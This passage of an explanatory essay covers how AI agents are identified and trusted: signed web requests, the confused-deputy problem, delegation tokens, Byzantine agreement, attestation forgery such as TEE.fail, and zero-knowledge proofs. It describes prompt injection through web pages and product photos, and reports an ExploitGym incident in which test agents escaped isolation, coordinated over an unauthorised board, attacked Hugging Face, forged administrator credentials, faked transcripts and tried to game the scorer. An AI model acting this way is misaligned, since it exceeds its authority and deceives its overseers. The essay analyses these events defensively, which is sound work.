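An agent can also identify itself to a site that issues no tokens. In *Web Bot Auth*, which engineers at Cloudflare and Google proposed, the agent adds a digital signature to its web requests. The agent's operator keeps a secret key and publishes the matching public key in a file at a standard location on its website.

The signature covers at least the domain name of the site the agent is visiting, the signature's creation and expiry times, an identifier for the key, and a label identifying it as a Web Bot Auth signature. It can also cover a random number the agent uses only once and the header that gives the location of the operator's keys.

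The site fetches the public key and checks that it matches the identifier. It then verifies the signature, confirms that the signature is for its own domain and has not expired, and can reject a request that reuses a random number. After that it applies its own policy, because a valid signature does not oblige it to let the agent in.

A signature is harder to fake than a user-agent string, which anyone can copy, because signing requires the operator's key, though keys can be stolen. A minimal signature shows only that the key's holder sent a request to the shop. It need not cover the particular page or the contents of an order. It also identifies the operator, not the customer, so a shop may want a delegation token as well.

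An agent that doesn't sign its requests can still look like an ordinary browser. Human visitors don't sign theirs either, so a site can learn almost nothing from a missing signature. The scheme therefore depends on agents gaining something by signing. In October 2025, Amazon's cloud business began offering Web Bot Auth for agents that use its hosted browser, and presented it as a way to meet fewer CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to stop bots. That is a good incentive on sites that welcome agents, but Amazon would probably have blocked Comet from its store if Comet had identified itself.

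### The confused deputy

Even if Amazon and Perplexity agreed on tokens and signatures tomorrow, a properly identified agent could still place an order the customer never wanted.

The programmer Norm Hardy described an early version of this problem in 1988. A company let its users run a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder, where it recorded usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. A user asked the compiler to save some output and gave the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills. Hardy called the compiler a *confused deputy* because it used one party's authority to carry out another's request.

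An agent misled by prompt injection is in the same position. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration by the browser company Brave in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page. Hidden instructions on the page led the agent to give the attacker access to the user's Perplexity account, taking email from the user's Gmail in the process. The attacker did not need the Gmail password because the user was already logged in.

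The same could happen inside a shop. A seller could hide instructions in a product photo, and an agent comparing products would read them. It might then choose the seller's product, write a false review or send a purchase to a stranger. The delegation token would still correctly name Maria and her agent, and the request's signature would still be valid. Labelling the photo as outside content does not reliably stop a model from obeying the hidden instructions, as the role experiments by Ye and colleagues showed.

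Educated Guesswork doubts that this is worse than an ordinary browser flaw, which can also give an attacker control of a customer's session. That seems right for a single victim. But good browser flaws are valuable, and few criminals would use one to steal a tablet. If prompt injection is easy, small thefts become worth attempting.

### Smaller permissions

The usual response is to give the agent less authority. A later OAuth standard, RFC 9396, lets a token carry detailed permissions instead of a broad label such as "shopping". Maria's token could allow one order of up to $40, sent to her saved address, within the next ten minutes. If the shop enforces these limits itself rather than relying on the agent to follow them, a malicious photo could not get the agent to send a laptop to someone else, though it might still lead the agent to buy a bad kettle for $39.

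Short token lifetimes help most when someone copies a token, because the copy soon stops working. They help much less against prompt injection, since a misled agent can place an order seconds after receiving a new token. They also help when the principal changes their mind, like the buyer in Reid and colleagues' example who lowered a spending limit during a negotiation. If the agent had to fetch a new token before closing the deal, the login server could apply the new limit.

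Someone has to turn a request into permissions before the work begins, which can be difficult. It is easy for "Reorder the same coffee", but "Find my sister a birthday present" could reasonably involve old messages, several shops and a flexible budget. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent keeps asking for more, and people who are asked constantly tend to approve without looking closely. Permissions that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent allowed to read Maria's order history and send messages could leak that history.

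Narrow permissions are still useful and would have made Brave's demonstration far less damaging. But they don't establish what an agent's principal wants, so an agent can stay within them and still overstep, even when nobody has attacked it.

### Standards and the privacy objection

In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how organisations could identify AI agents, authorise them and link their actions to a responsible human. It asked for comments by 2 April. The paper proposes a project to demonstrate existing standards, including OAuth, and sets no requirements. It focuses on agents inside organisations, where one party can set the rules, so it is less useful to an online shop dealing with someone else's browser agent.

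The IETF's work is closer to Amazon's problem. In 2025 it formed a working group to develop Web Bot Auth. Separately, engineers submitted drafts on delegation. One would extend OAuth so that the consent page names the particular agent and the resulting token records both the user and the agent. Another, from March 2026, argues that agents can mostly use existing standards for software identity. Anyone can submit a draft, and it carries no official weight unless the IETF adopts and approves it.

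Some of the opposition to these schemes comes from people who don't sell shopping agents. Educated Guesswork objects to the principle that a website may dictate which software its visitors use. Browsers have long let people block adverts, enlarge text or have a page read aloud without the site's permission. If Amazon can require an agent to identify itself and then refuse it, another site could use the same power against ad blockers.

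Identifying agents also creates records about their users. If an agent's signature names its operator, every site can see which AI company a visitor uses. Giving each user a separate key would be worse, because sites could combine their records and track one person across the web. Engineers can avoid some of this with *anonymous credentials*, which prove that a trusted issuer has approved the visitor without revealing which visitor it is. These suit a news site that only wants to limit automated traffic.

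The loss of privacy is smaller in a case like Amazon v. Perplexity, because a logged-in customer has already given Amazon a name, an address and a payment card. From an "act" field, Amazon would learn only that an agent is present and whose it is. The customer's larger worry is what Amazon would do with that information, and a rule against refusing agents merely for identifying themselves would address that worry more directly than disguising the agent.

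## The Hugging Face incident and signed messages between agents

Delegation tokens and signed requests help a website identify the agent it is dealing with. Agents that work together also need to identify one another. In July 2026, more than a thousand agents tried to do this on a message board that had no login.

OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. It started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for each other on an internal server that supplied software packages. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how ExploitGym's scorer worked.

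These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI going through the agents' messages and reasoning.

### Names that anyone could write

Each agent on the board made up its own name, often from the name or number of its task, and wrote it into the text of each message. When one newcomer found that PHASEONE10841 already had the same task, it gave its own name a different ending so that others could tell the two apart. METR later traced messages to the agents' transcripts and found that a name usually belonged to one agent, but the agents had only the text of the messages to judge by.

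The agents took orders from each other anyway. As they began sharing tools and files, they developed conventions for claiming ownership of something, posting HOLD to make others wait, and posting VETO to stop a plan. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent called JAN183411 telling the "swarm" to hold while it prepared to copy data out of Hugging Face, and others waited for its permission to continue. Another agent had paused because it recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task. When a different agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

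Some agents ignored such messages, and others complained about them on the board. Deferring also did some good. When one agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. But no agent that received a GO or a VETO could verify who had sent it, and no human had authorized any of these agents to decide.

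### How the agents began signing

Around 07:00 UTC on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had mistakenly posted under another agent's name and set off something it had not intended. Another agent suspected that a message might come from a malicious impostor, since anyone could post under any name. An agent called CDA23 then announced that future GO messages would need a signature. It posted a public key under its name and added a signature to the end of its messages. The key was for Ed25519, a common signature scheme, so other agents could check the signatures with ordinary software.

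Several agents did. One checked CDA23's first signed message and then two more, a question and a plan that asked some agents to hold. At about 08:00 it reported that the signatures were valid and that it would hold. Another agent followed the example and made its own key, which it planned to use only for high-stakes approvals and acknowledgements. By the end of the day at least 19 agents had posted public keys, and METR counted 429 signed messages. That was less than 1% of the roughly 63,000 readable messages the agents had posted that week, but signing had begun less than a day earlier and many agents had already stopped running.

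Each agent decided for itself whether to check signatures. One asked itself whether it should verify a signature, apparently did not, and then reported that it had acted "per SIGNED" authorisation. Ash, the agent in the Shapira study, made a similar mistake when it compared user IDs in one channel but not in the next. The remedy is similar too, in that software can check every signature and discard messages that fail before the model reads anything, so a message that only looks signed has no effect.

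Nobody had vouched for the link between the name CDA23 and its key, so even agents that checked carefully accepted the first agent to post a key under that name as CDA23. Engineers call this *trust on first use*. Remote-login software often works this way, remembering a server's key from the first connection and warning the user if it later changes. The method catches an impostor who posts a key after the real owner does, but an impostor who posts first passes every later check and makes the real owner look like the fake.

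According to METR, CDA23 was coordinating a break-in to the package server and, less certainly, what remained of the attack on Hugging Face. Its signatures could show that an order came from CDA23, but CDA23 had no authority to give the order. If the scheme worked as intended, it helped organise an unauthorised operation.

### The Byzantine generals

Computer scientists had studied how a group can coordinate when some members lie long before there were AI agents. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined several generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. Some may be traitors. In the basic version, one commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and a solution must meet two conditions:

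- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

"Loyal" means only that a general follows the agreed procedure. A traitor can do anything, including telling different generals different things.

The smallest interesting case has a commander, two lieutenants and one traitor. The order is either "attack" or "retreat", and the lieutenants can compare notes after receiving it. Consider what Lieutenant 1 hears in two situations:

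| Who is the traitor? | The commander tells Lieutenant 1 | Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 | "Attack" | "He told me to retreat" |
| The commander | "Attack" | "He told me to retreat" |

In the top row, the commander ordered both lieutenants to attack, and Lieutenant 2 lies about his order. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because a loyal lieutenant has to obey a loyal commander. In the bottom row, the commander sent contradictory orders, and Lieutenant 2 reports his order honestly. Lieutenant 1 hears the same words as in the top row, so he must attack again.

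By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat if the commander tells him to, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. So a traitorous commander can make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats, which breaks the rule that they obey the same order. Further rounds of messages don't help, because the traitor can keep his story consistent.

Lamport and colleagues extend this to larger groups with a neat argument. Suppose someone had a method that worked for six generals with two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of two of the six. A single traitor among the three would control only two parts, which the method can tolerate, so the three would reach agreement. But three generals with one traitor cannot do this, so no such method for six exists. In general, with *n* generals and *m* traitors, agreement on unsigned messages requires

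*n* ≥ 3*m* + 1.

Four generals are therefore enough to tolerate one traitor. Each of the three lieutenants passes the order he received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal one still has two true copies. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three versions, so they make the same choice. The number of messages rises quickly with more traitors. The paper's procedure takes 9 messages for four generals with one traitor and 156 for seven generals with two.

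By this formula, a group of 1,200 agents could tolerate 399 traitors. But the proof assumes that every message arrives correctly, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can tell when a message is missing. Agents reading the board could not be sure who had sent a message. One dishonest agent could have posted as any number of others, so the formula gave the group no protection.

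The generals also need a rule for when no message arrives. In the paper, a lieutenant who receives no order retreats. One agent on the board instead proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered.

### What signatures change

Suppose the commander signs his orders. If he is loyal and orders an attack, a treacherous Lieutenant 2 can no longer convince Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat, because Lieutenant 2 would have to show a retreat order with the commander's signature. Lieutenant 1 ignores him and attacks.

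Signatures let three generals cope with one traitor, even if the traitor is the commander. He can still sign one order to attack and another to retreat, but when the lieutenants show each other their orders, both see that he signed contradictory ones. They then know he is a traitor, and both follow the default, which is to retreat.

Lamport and colleagues show that with unforgeable signed messages, the loyal generals can reach agreement however many traitors there are. The generals need more rounds of passing orders along when there are more traitors, because a traitor may hold back a signed order until the last moment.

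A shared message board solves part of the generals' problem. If everyone reads the same board and nobody can alter it, a commander who posts "attack" there cannot secretly tell half the lieutenants to retreat. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but found no case where they succeeded. The board mostly lacked a reliable way to identify who sent each message, which signatures could provide to any agent that checked them.

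Inside one organisation, it is often simpler to have the software that carries messages between agents add the sender's name. The software knows which agent it received each message from, and it can prevent the agent from changing the name. Signatures are more useful when a message passes between companies or through a system that the recipient doesn't trust. Neither method would have been the right fix for the ExploitGym agents, because OpenAI did not want them to communicate. OpenAI has an official collaboration tool for agents that are supposed to work together.

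### Testing the assumptions on agents

The generals start with a fixed list of who is in the army, but the board had no list of its members. Fifty-three agents posted within three hours of its first message, hundreds more joined over the following days, and many disappeared at the same time early on 12 July. Nothing stopped one agent from using several names, and each name could have had its own key.

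This matters most when a group votes. Suppose four agents are voting on whether to release some code, and a dishonest one loses three to one. If it can add three more identities, it wins four to three, and all seven votes have valid signatures. The AISI agent that invented supporters for its code was trying to gain this kind of advantage.

The vote also shows that the number of traitors still matters when messages are signed. Signatures let the honest agents agree on what each identity said, however many identities are lying. But if the group then follows the majority, a dishonest majority gets its way. Lamport and colleagues treat reaching agreement and avoiding a bad plan as separate goals. Loyal generals should adopt the same plan, and a *small number* of traitors should not be able to make that plan a bad one.

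Engineers can often justify assuming a limit on the number of faulty machines, since hardware tends to fail one piece at a time. That assumption is harder to justify for copies of one model, because a message that persuades one copy to ignore its instructions may well persuade the rest. The number of traitors can therefore go from none to nearly all in a few hours. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to one internal research model, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 533 agents already active on the board before the attack began, more than 90% joined. The agents that joined were traitors from OpenAI's point of view, and no voting rule among the agents would have protected OpenAI.

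OpenAI quotes some agents that recognised the activity as unethical and refused to take part. A majority vote would have overruled them. A monitor that stopped everything whenever a single trusted agent objected might have acted on their objections, but it would also have let any mistaken or malicious agent halt the work.

### Keeping the key away from the agent

The generals' signatures also have to be impossible to forge. Modern signature schemes are close enough in practice, as long as nobody else gets the secret key. OpenAI reports that agents obtained the package server's signing key and forged administrator credentials on 13 July, the same day that signing began on the board. It also reports that agents running on another model forged such credentials again on 19 July, using key material left in readable storage.

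The package server accepted the forged credentials because their signatures were valid. The cryptography worked, but people and systems had failed to look after the key properly, a task engineers call *custody*. Custody is particularly difficult with agents because they search files as part of their ordinary work, and an agent that creates its own key will often leave it in a file or in its notes.

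A safer design keeps the key in a *hardware security module*, a tamper-resistant device that creates the key internally and does not let it out. Cloud companies offer the same function as an online service. To sign a message, an agent sends it, or a short digest of it, to the device. The device checks that this agent may use the key and sends back a signature. Because the key is not stored on the agent's machine, the agent cannot find it there and copy it.

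This also lets the operator control when signing stops. Someone who steals the key can keep signing until everyone has learned to reject it. If the key has never left the device, the operator can stop the agent from signing anything new by withdrawing its access. The token vault described by Otsuka and colleagues protects passwords and access tokens in much the same way.

It also has the vault's weakness, because an agent allowed to request signatures can request bad ones. If a stranger's text leads the agent to approve a payment, the device will return a valid signature. A device that receives only a message's digest cannot check whether the message is HOLD or GO.

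An agent could also collect signatures while it has access and use them after losing it, or another agent could copy an old signed GO and repost it after the situation has changed. The signed text should therefore name the action, the intended recipient and an expiry time, much as Web Bot Auth signatures name a site and expire.

If the signing service receives the whole message in a fixed format, it can let an agent sign routine updates on its own, refuse to sign payments above a limit, and require a person's confirmation before signing anything that allows a serious action to go ahead. A false GO might cause an agent to delete a database, which is much worse than the time usually lost to a false HOLD. So an operator could let an agent sign HOLD freely, while watching for one that blocks the others by posting it repeatedly, and keep the key for GO where only a human can use it.

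The service should also keep a record of every request where the agent can't reach it. The agents in this incident worked hard to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found at least 96 transcripts with faked tool calls, all apparently small tests. A signing log would have shown what an agent asked the service to sign, even if the agent's transcript showed something else. But like the signed logs that Reid and colleagues recommend, it couldn't show that the signed statement was true.

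OpenAI plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and resist manipulation through unverified channels. This should help with messages that no signing system covers. But it would be a poor substitute for a software check on GO messages, because a trained model can still be persuaded, especially by another copy of itself that reasons the same way.

### Copies as witnesses

Suppose all of this works, so that ten agents each have a well-protected key and nobody has invented an identity. If all ten sign a statement that some code is safe, how much more should you believe it than if one had signed?

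Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives a way to think about this. Let Θ be the fact in question, *R* the reports you already have, and *Z* a new report. Bara calls *Z* an *epistemic Sybil* if

*I*(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0.

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much you learn about Θ from *Z* once you know *R*. An epistemic Sybil may come from a real, honest agent and use entirely new wording, but it adds no new information about the fact. It increases apparent support without the extra identities used in a classic Sybil attack.

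Bara's first theorem shows that you can't always detect the problem by reading the reports. Suppose Θ is the answer to a yes-or-no question, with even odds beforehand, and each report is correct with probability *p* > 1/2. You receive two reports, and the answer in both is yes.

If the second report is a copy of the first, it adds nothing, and the probability that the answer is yes is still *p*. If the two reporters made independent errors, the probability is

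*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

For *p* = 0.7, this gives 0.70 for the copy and about 0.845 for independent reports. But the reports look the same in both cases. Any fixed rule that sees only the reports and knows *p* must therefore give the same answer both times, and it will be wrong at least once. The theorem says that its larger error is at least half the gap between the two correct answers:

δ(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) / (2[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²]).

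This is about 0.072 when *p* is 0.7. A rule can keep its error that low by always giving about 0.77, which is too high for copies and too low for independent reports.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so good guesses are still possible. Someone who knew that half of all such reports were copies could choose an answer that worked well on average. An organisation that starts its own agents can do better still by recording what each of them reads. Those records are more useful here than signatures, which don't show where a claim originated.

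Agents that read the same source are rarely exact copies, since one may notice something that another missed. Bara models this by giving the source an error with variance σ², and giving each agent an additional reading error with variance ν². If those reading errors are independent, more agents help to average them out, but they can never remove the source's own error. If the agents share a model, their reading errors may also have a correlation γ. The precision of the combined estimate (one divided by its variance) then approaches

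1 / (σ² + γν²)

as the number of agents grows. The larger γ is, the lower this ceiling.

To measure the effect, Bara had a small language model read short memos about fictional companies and estimate each company's revenue. The source's variance was about 2,519 and the reading variance about 5,108, with a correlation of about 0.72 between reading errors on the same memo. Under the formula, an unlimited number of agents reading one memo would count as only about 1.2 independent reports. They would count as about three if their reading errors were uncorrelated.

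Treating the estimates as independent makes people badly overconfident. Bara combined them this way and calculated ranges that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. With one report, the ranges contained it 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, they contained it only 26.3% of the time because they had become far too narrow.

Sixteen reports on a single memo gave ranges that were right 40.0% of the time, compared with 92.7% when each report came from a different memo. The same model wrote all the reports. Copies of one model can therefore provide useful evidence if they read different sources, at least on a task like this one, where the model's mistakes on one memo had little to do with its mistakes on another. Using different memos would not remove a bias that affected every memo in the same direction.

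Bara tried to identify reports that shared a source by grouping those with similarly worded explanations, but the method worked poorly. Changing how the reports looked altered the average number of groups by about 1.4, while a fourfold change in the true number of sources altered it by only 0.04. The test covered one method and one small model, but the task should be harder when an agent can rewrite a report in any style.

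The ExploitGym agents made a mistake of this kind. They worked out how to produce the secret strings, or *flags*, that counted as correct answers. But they believed, based on the published ExploitGym paper, that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check. OpenAI's version didn't have it, so according to METR they could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

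Their agreement was weak evidence because much of it came from one paper, which nearly identical models had interpreted the same way. The mistake was also hard to correct, since an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer and normally couldn't tell the others what had happened.

The same agents corrected themselves on another question. Their working environments sometimes reset without warning, and an early theory was that they were running out of memory. The theory lost support when agents began reporting resets that happened while they were using very little memory. Each report described a separate event, so it added evidence that another reading of the same paper could not.

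METR ran into the problem in its own investigation. Its three researchers had far too much material to read, so they gave most of it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One of these reviewers summarised a case in which an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code under a harmless-looking description. The summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked another GPT-5.6 Sol agent to review the case, it answered that the first reviewer might have *overstated* the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

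## TEE.fail and hardware attestation

A signing service can keep a secret key away from an agent, but its signatures don't show what software requested them, so a tampered agent with the same access would get the same signatures. Hardware attestation is meant to provide that information by having the processor sign a statement of what it is running. In October 2025, the TEE.fail paper showed how to forge these statements for recent Intel server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

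### How a machine reports on itself

Suppose a bank will give an agent a payment key only if the agent runs an approved program. The agent is on a rented server that the bank has never seen. RFC 9334, an informational IETF document from 2023, defines the roles here. The server is the *attester*, which produces evidence about itself. A *verifier* checks the evidence, and the bank is the *relying party*, which decides what to do with the result. The bank can run the verifier itself or use an outside service.

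The exchange usually goes like this:

1. When the agent starts, the server's hardware measures the software by computing a *hash*, a short digest that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
2. The verifier sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
3. A protected key in the processor signs the measurement, the firmware version and the random number together.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the number, then compares the measurement with the expected one, which usually comes from the software's publisher.
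5. The bank decides whether to hand over the payment key.

In the notation used earlier for key checks, the processor computes σ = Sign(K⁻¹, (*m*, *v*, *c*)), where *m* is the measurement, *v* the firmware version and *c* the verifier's challenge. Without *c*, the server could run the approved program once, save the report, and keep presenting it after switching to another program.

### Where the chain of trust ends

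A signed measurement offers little protection if the server's owner can change the program afterwards or read the payment key out of memory. Attestation therefore usually comes with a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a processor feature that isolates a program and encrypts its memory so that even the machine's administrator should be unable to read or alter it. Intel's SGX protects individual programs, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, and Nvidia's Confidential Computing protects computation on its AI processors.

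The verifier still needs a reason to believe that the signing key belongs to a real TEE. For SEV-SNP, it follows a chain of certificates up to a root key held by AMD, which it trusts without further checks. Nvidia's chain similarly depends on the manufacturer, which says it fuses a private key into each chip during production and never exposes the key to software.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, lists AMD's firmware and whoever physically hosts the machine among the things users still have to trust. In a cloud, the host is usually also the company whose software manages the virtual machines. Customers are thus supposed to distrust the company as an administrator but trust it not to tamper with the hardware. This makes some sense because tampering with guarded hardware is likely to involve more people and leave more traces than changing software, which one administrator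 can do quietly.

The firmware version matters because attackers may know the flaws in old releases. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how AMD ties the signing key to the version. Each chip has a secret root seed *s*. Simplified to a single piece of firmware, version *v* works from the seed

*s*ᵥ = *H*^(255−*v*)(*s*),

where *H* is a hash function and the exponent is the number of times the chip applies it. Version 10 gets the root seed hashed 245 times, and version 11 gets it hashed 244 times. Version 11 can work out version 10's seed by hashing once more, but nobody can run a hash backwards to go the other way. An attacker who takes over old firmware therefore can't sign as new firmware, as long as *s* stays secret.

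### What the researchers forged

The October 2025 attack, TEE.fail, requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, note that earlier work put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts and think a hobbyist could do the same.

On Intel machines, the TEE.fail researchers extracted a key that underpins attestation for both SGX and TDX, which let them sign any report they liked. The key came from a machine with Intel's "UpToDate" status, so installing every available update would not have prevented the attack. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at Ritual, which is building a network that uses TEEs, the attack took about 15 minutes. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements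 and still passed at the highest trust level. A verifier that compared the measurements with expected values would have rejected that report, but the forger could just as easily have copied in the expected values.

Chuang and colleagues bypassed Nvidia's protections indirectly. They combined their forged Intel reports with a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer, which let them pass the checks while running AI workloads with no TEE. On AMD's newest chips, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. This differs from forging AMD's own reports, but it would be just as bad for the bank, which would keep its payment key in the same kind of virtual machine.

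Intel and AMD both replied that they had not promised to prevent physical attacks of this kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the research covers its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigations. At the time, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

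A fix would be difficult in any case because the weakness is in how the processor encrypts memory, which Intel told the researchers it could not change with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also concludes that a repair requires modifying the hardware. AMD has used firmware to patch another physical flaw, even though that flaw was also outside its threat model. It released the patch in December 2025 as an extra precaution, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

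The vendors' position is consistent with their documentation, but it doesn't suit everyone who uses their chips. Chuang and colleagues point out that many blockchain projects let any machine join if it presents a valid attestation, regardless of its location or owner. Those projects adopted TEEs so that users would not have to trust the operators, who have physical access to the machines.

### Forgeries without physical access

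Two results from 2026 are more worrying for agent security because the attacks need only software. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack that lets a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of AMD-protected virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. The attack worked every time. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* says the attacker needs administrator privileges on the host and that the flaw affects some Zen 5 chips. AMD has released or scheduled fixes.

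Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from AMD's third-generation server chips, Milan, the first to offer SEV-SNP. They started with full control of the host's software, and the seed let them forge reports for any firmware version. AMD decided it did not need to act because the attack begins with a flaw it already knew about. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* says that firmware from 2021 onwards fixes that flaw.

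AMD's answer is unconvincing for SEV-SNP. A hostile host can reinstall the old firmware. AMD introduced versioned keys to stop an attacker who compromises old firmware from posing as an up-to-date system, but Shen and Qin showed that this protection fails on Milan processors. A cautious verifier could refuse all attestation reports from Milan.

What an attacker can do therefore depends on where it sits:

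| Attacker | Physical attack such as TEE.fail | Attack through the host's software |
|---|---|---|
| Agent confined to its own virtual machine | No | No |
| Agent with administrator control of the host | No | Yes, on affected chips |
| Operator with servers in its own building | Yes | Yes, on affected chips |

An agent can't attach equipment to a server, though an agent with money might try to hire somebody who can. Gaining administrator control is more realistic. Some of the ExploitGym agents forged administrator credentials for an internal server. That server wasn't hosting protected virtual machines, but if an agent forged such credentials for a server that was, it could attempt what Shen and Qin did.

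The operator has the widest choice of attacks and often the clearest motive. An operator who owns the building where the hardware runs may want to pass off altered agents as approved ones, or to read the secrets that customers send to those agents.

### Showing where the machine is

If physical attacks are cheap, a relying party needs to know who has custody of the machine, which ordinary attestation doesn't show. The Ritual engineer notes that Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, so anyone can run it on an Intel server in a basement and get a report that looks just like one from a Google data centre.

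Attacks are harder in a guarded data centre. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and several layers of access control, so an attacker would probably need help from inside. After TEE.fail, several projects began checking that machines were in guarded data centres. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter option, in which users list the individual processors they trust and send secrets only to those.

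Intel has specified a more general method called Platform Ownership Endorsement. The company that runs a server signs a statement that it controls the processor with a particular identifier, which also appears in the processor's attestation reports. If someone steals a key from the machine, a factory reset gives the processor a new identifier and the old endorsement stops working. Intel had not released the tools for this when the Ritual engineer wrote, and AMD had announced no equivalent. A volunteer effort, Proof of Cloud, instead sends people to confirm that a provider has a given machine. This works even if the provider won't sign anything, but someone has to check each processor.

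These remedies require users to trust the operator again, which many had hoped to avoid. They also change who can take part. According to the same post, every network that publicly responded to the attacks either already had admission controls beyond attestation or added them.

If three companies run the same program on the same input, one honest company is enough to expose a false result. But using several companies makes secrets harder to protect, because the payment key can leak from any company that holds a copy. Comparing results is also harder with agents than with ordinary programs, because two honest runs of the same agent may differ.

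### What a truthful report leaves open

When the chip is sound, the data centre is well guarded and the report is genuine, the bank knows that the approved program started on a real TEE. If the operator starts a thousand copies, they all have the same measurement because they are the same program.

The bank can tell the copies apart if each one creates its own key pair inside the TEE and includes the public key in its signed report. This ties each key pair to one running copy, which improves on the shared keys that Otsuka and colleagues describe. But one operator can still run a thousand distinct copies, so limiting how many identities a person may have requires other methods.

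The measurement also covers the software at launch, not what the agent reads afterwards. Ash could edit the files that held its memory and instructions, and a measurement of the OpenClaw program would have been the same before and after the tester persuaded Ash to delete them. A designer could include the instruction files in the measurement and make them read-only. This would prevent that change, but a message could still persuade the agent to do something else.

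Many agents also send their text to a model on another company's servers, so attesting the agent's own machine covers the harness but not the model that makes the decisions. Even when the measurement covers everything, someone must have examined the program and judged it safe, because a matching hash shows only that it is the same program. Accurate attestation would have confirmed that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own models, started by OpenAI.

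### Proving a computation without trusting a chip

A verifier can check what a program did without relying on a chip maker's key. The machine runs a program *P* on a public input *x* and a private input *w*, gets the output *y*, and produces a proof π. The verifier checks π against *x*, *y* and a fingerprint of *P*. If the check passes, the verifier can be almost certain that some *w* exists for which *P*(*x*, *w*) = *y*. In a *zero-knowledge* proof, the verifier learns nothing else about *w*.

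The check is much quicker than running the program again. Roughly, the prover records the run as a table with one row per step, where each row must follow from the previous one by fixed rules. Many proof systems encode this table as polynomials over the whole numbers modulo a large prime *p*, so that two particular polynomials are identical only if every step followed the rules. The prover commits to the polynomials, and the verifier then compares those two at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so the verifier accepts a false proof with probability at most *d*/*p*. If *d* is a million and *p* is about 10³⁸, this probability is about 1 in 10³².

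The proof still works when a dishonest operator owns the machine, the situation in which TEEs are weakest, because there is no manufacturer's key to steal. The verifier relies on the mathematics and on the proof software having no serious bugs. But the proof hides *w* only from the verifier. The operator who runs the program can see everything, so a proof can't replace a TEE for keeping a payment key secret. Producing a proof also takes far more computation than running the program, which is a major obstacle for large language models.

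### BAID: the program as identity

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2025) describes BAID, a system that uses these proofs to tie an agent to its code and its owner. The paper argues that a key shows neither who is operating an agent nor which program is using the key. BAID therefore gives each agent an identifier built from a fingerprint of its program, a hash of its security settings, its owner's identifier and a readable name. The owner records this identifier on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that is very hard to alter.

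When the agent deals with a stranger, it has to prove three things. The first is that the operator's face matches the owner's. Software turns a camera image into a list of 128 numbers, **a**, and compares it with a stored list, **b**. The proof shows that

(**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖) ≥ τ

for a set threshold τ, without revealing either list. The agent then proves that its settings match the hash on the blockchain. Finally, it proves that it ran the registered program at every turn of the conversation. Each turn's proof includes a check of the previous one, so nobody can drop or reorder turns without breaking the chain. The owner separately signs a credential that sets out the task, the permissions and an expiry date.

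The face check looks like the weakest part. The formula tests whether two lists of numbers are similar, but not whether a camera just produced one of them. A copy of the stored list would match perfectly, and a capable agent may be able to read that list because BAID keeps it in the agent's own configuration. The check therefore depends on a camera and storage that the agent can't tamper with, which again requires trusted hardware.

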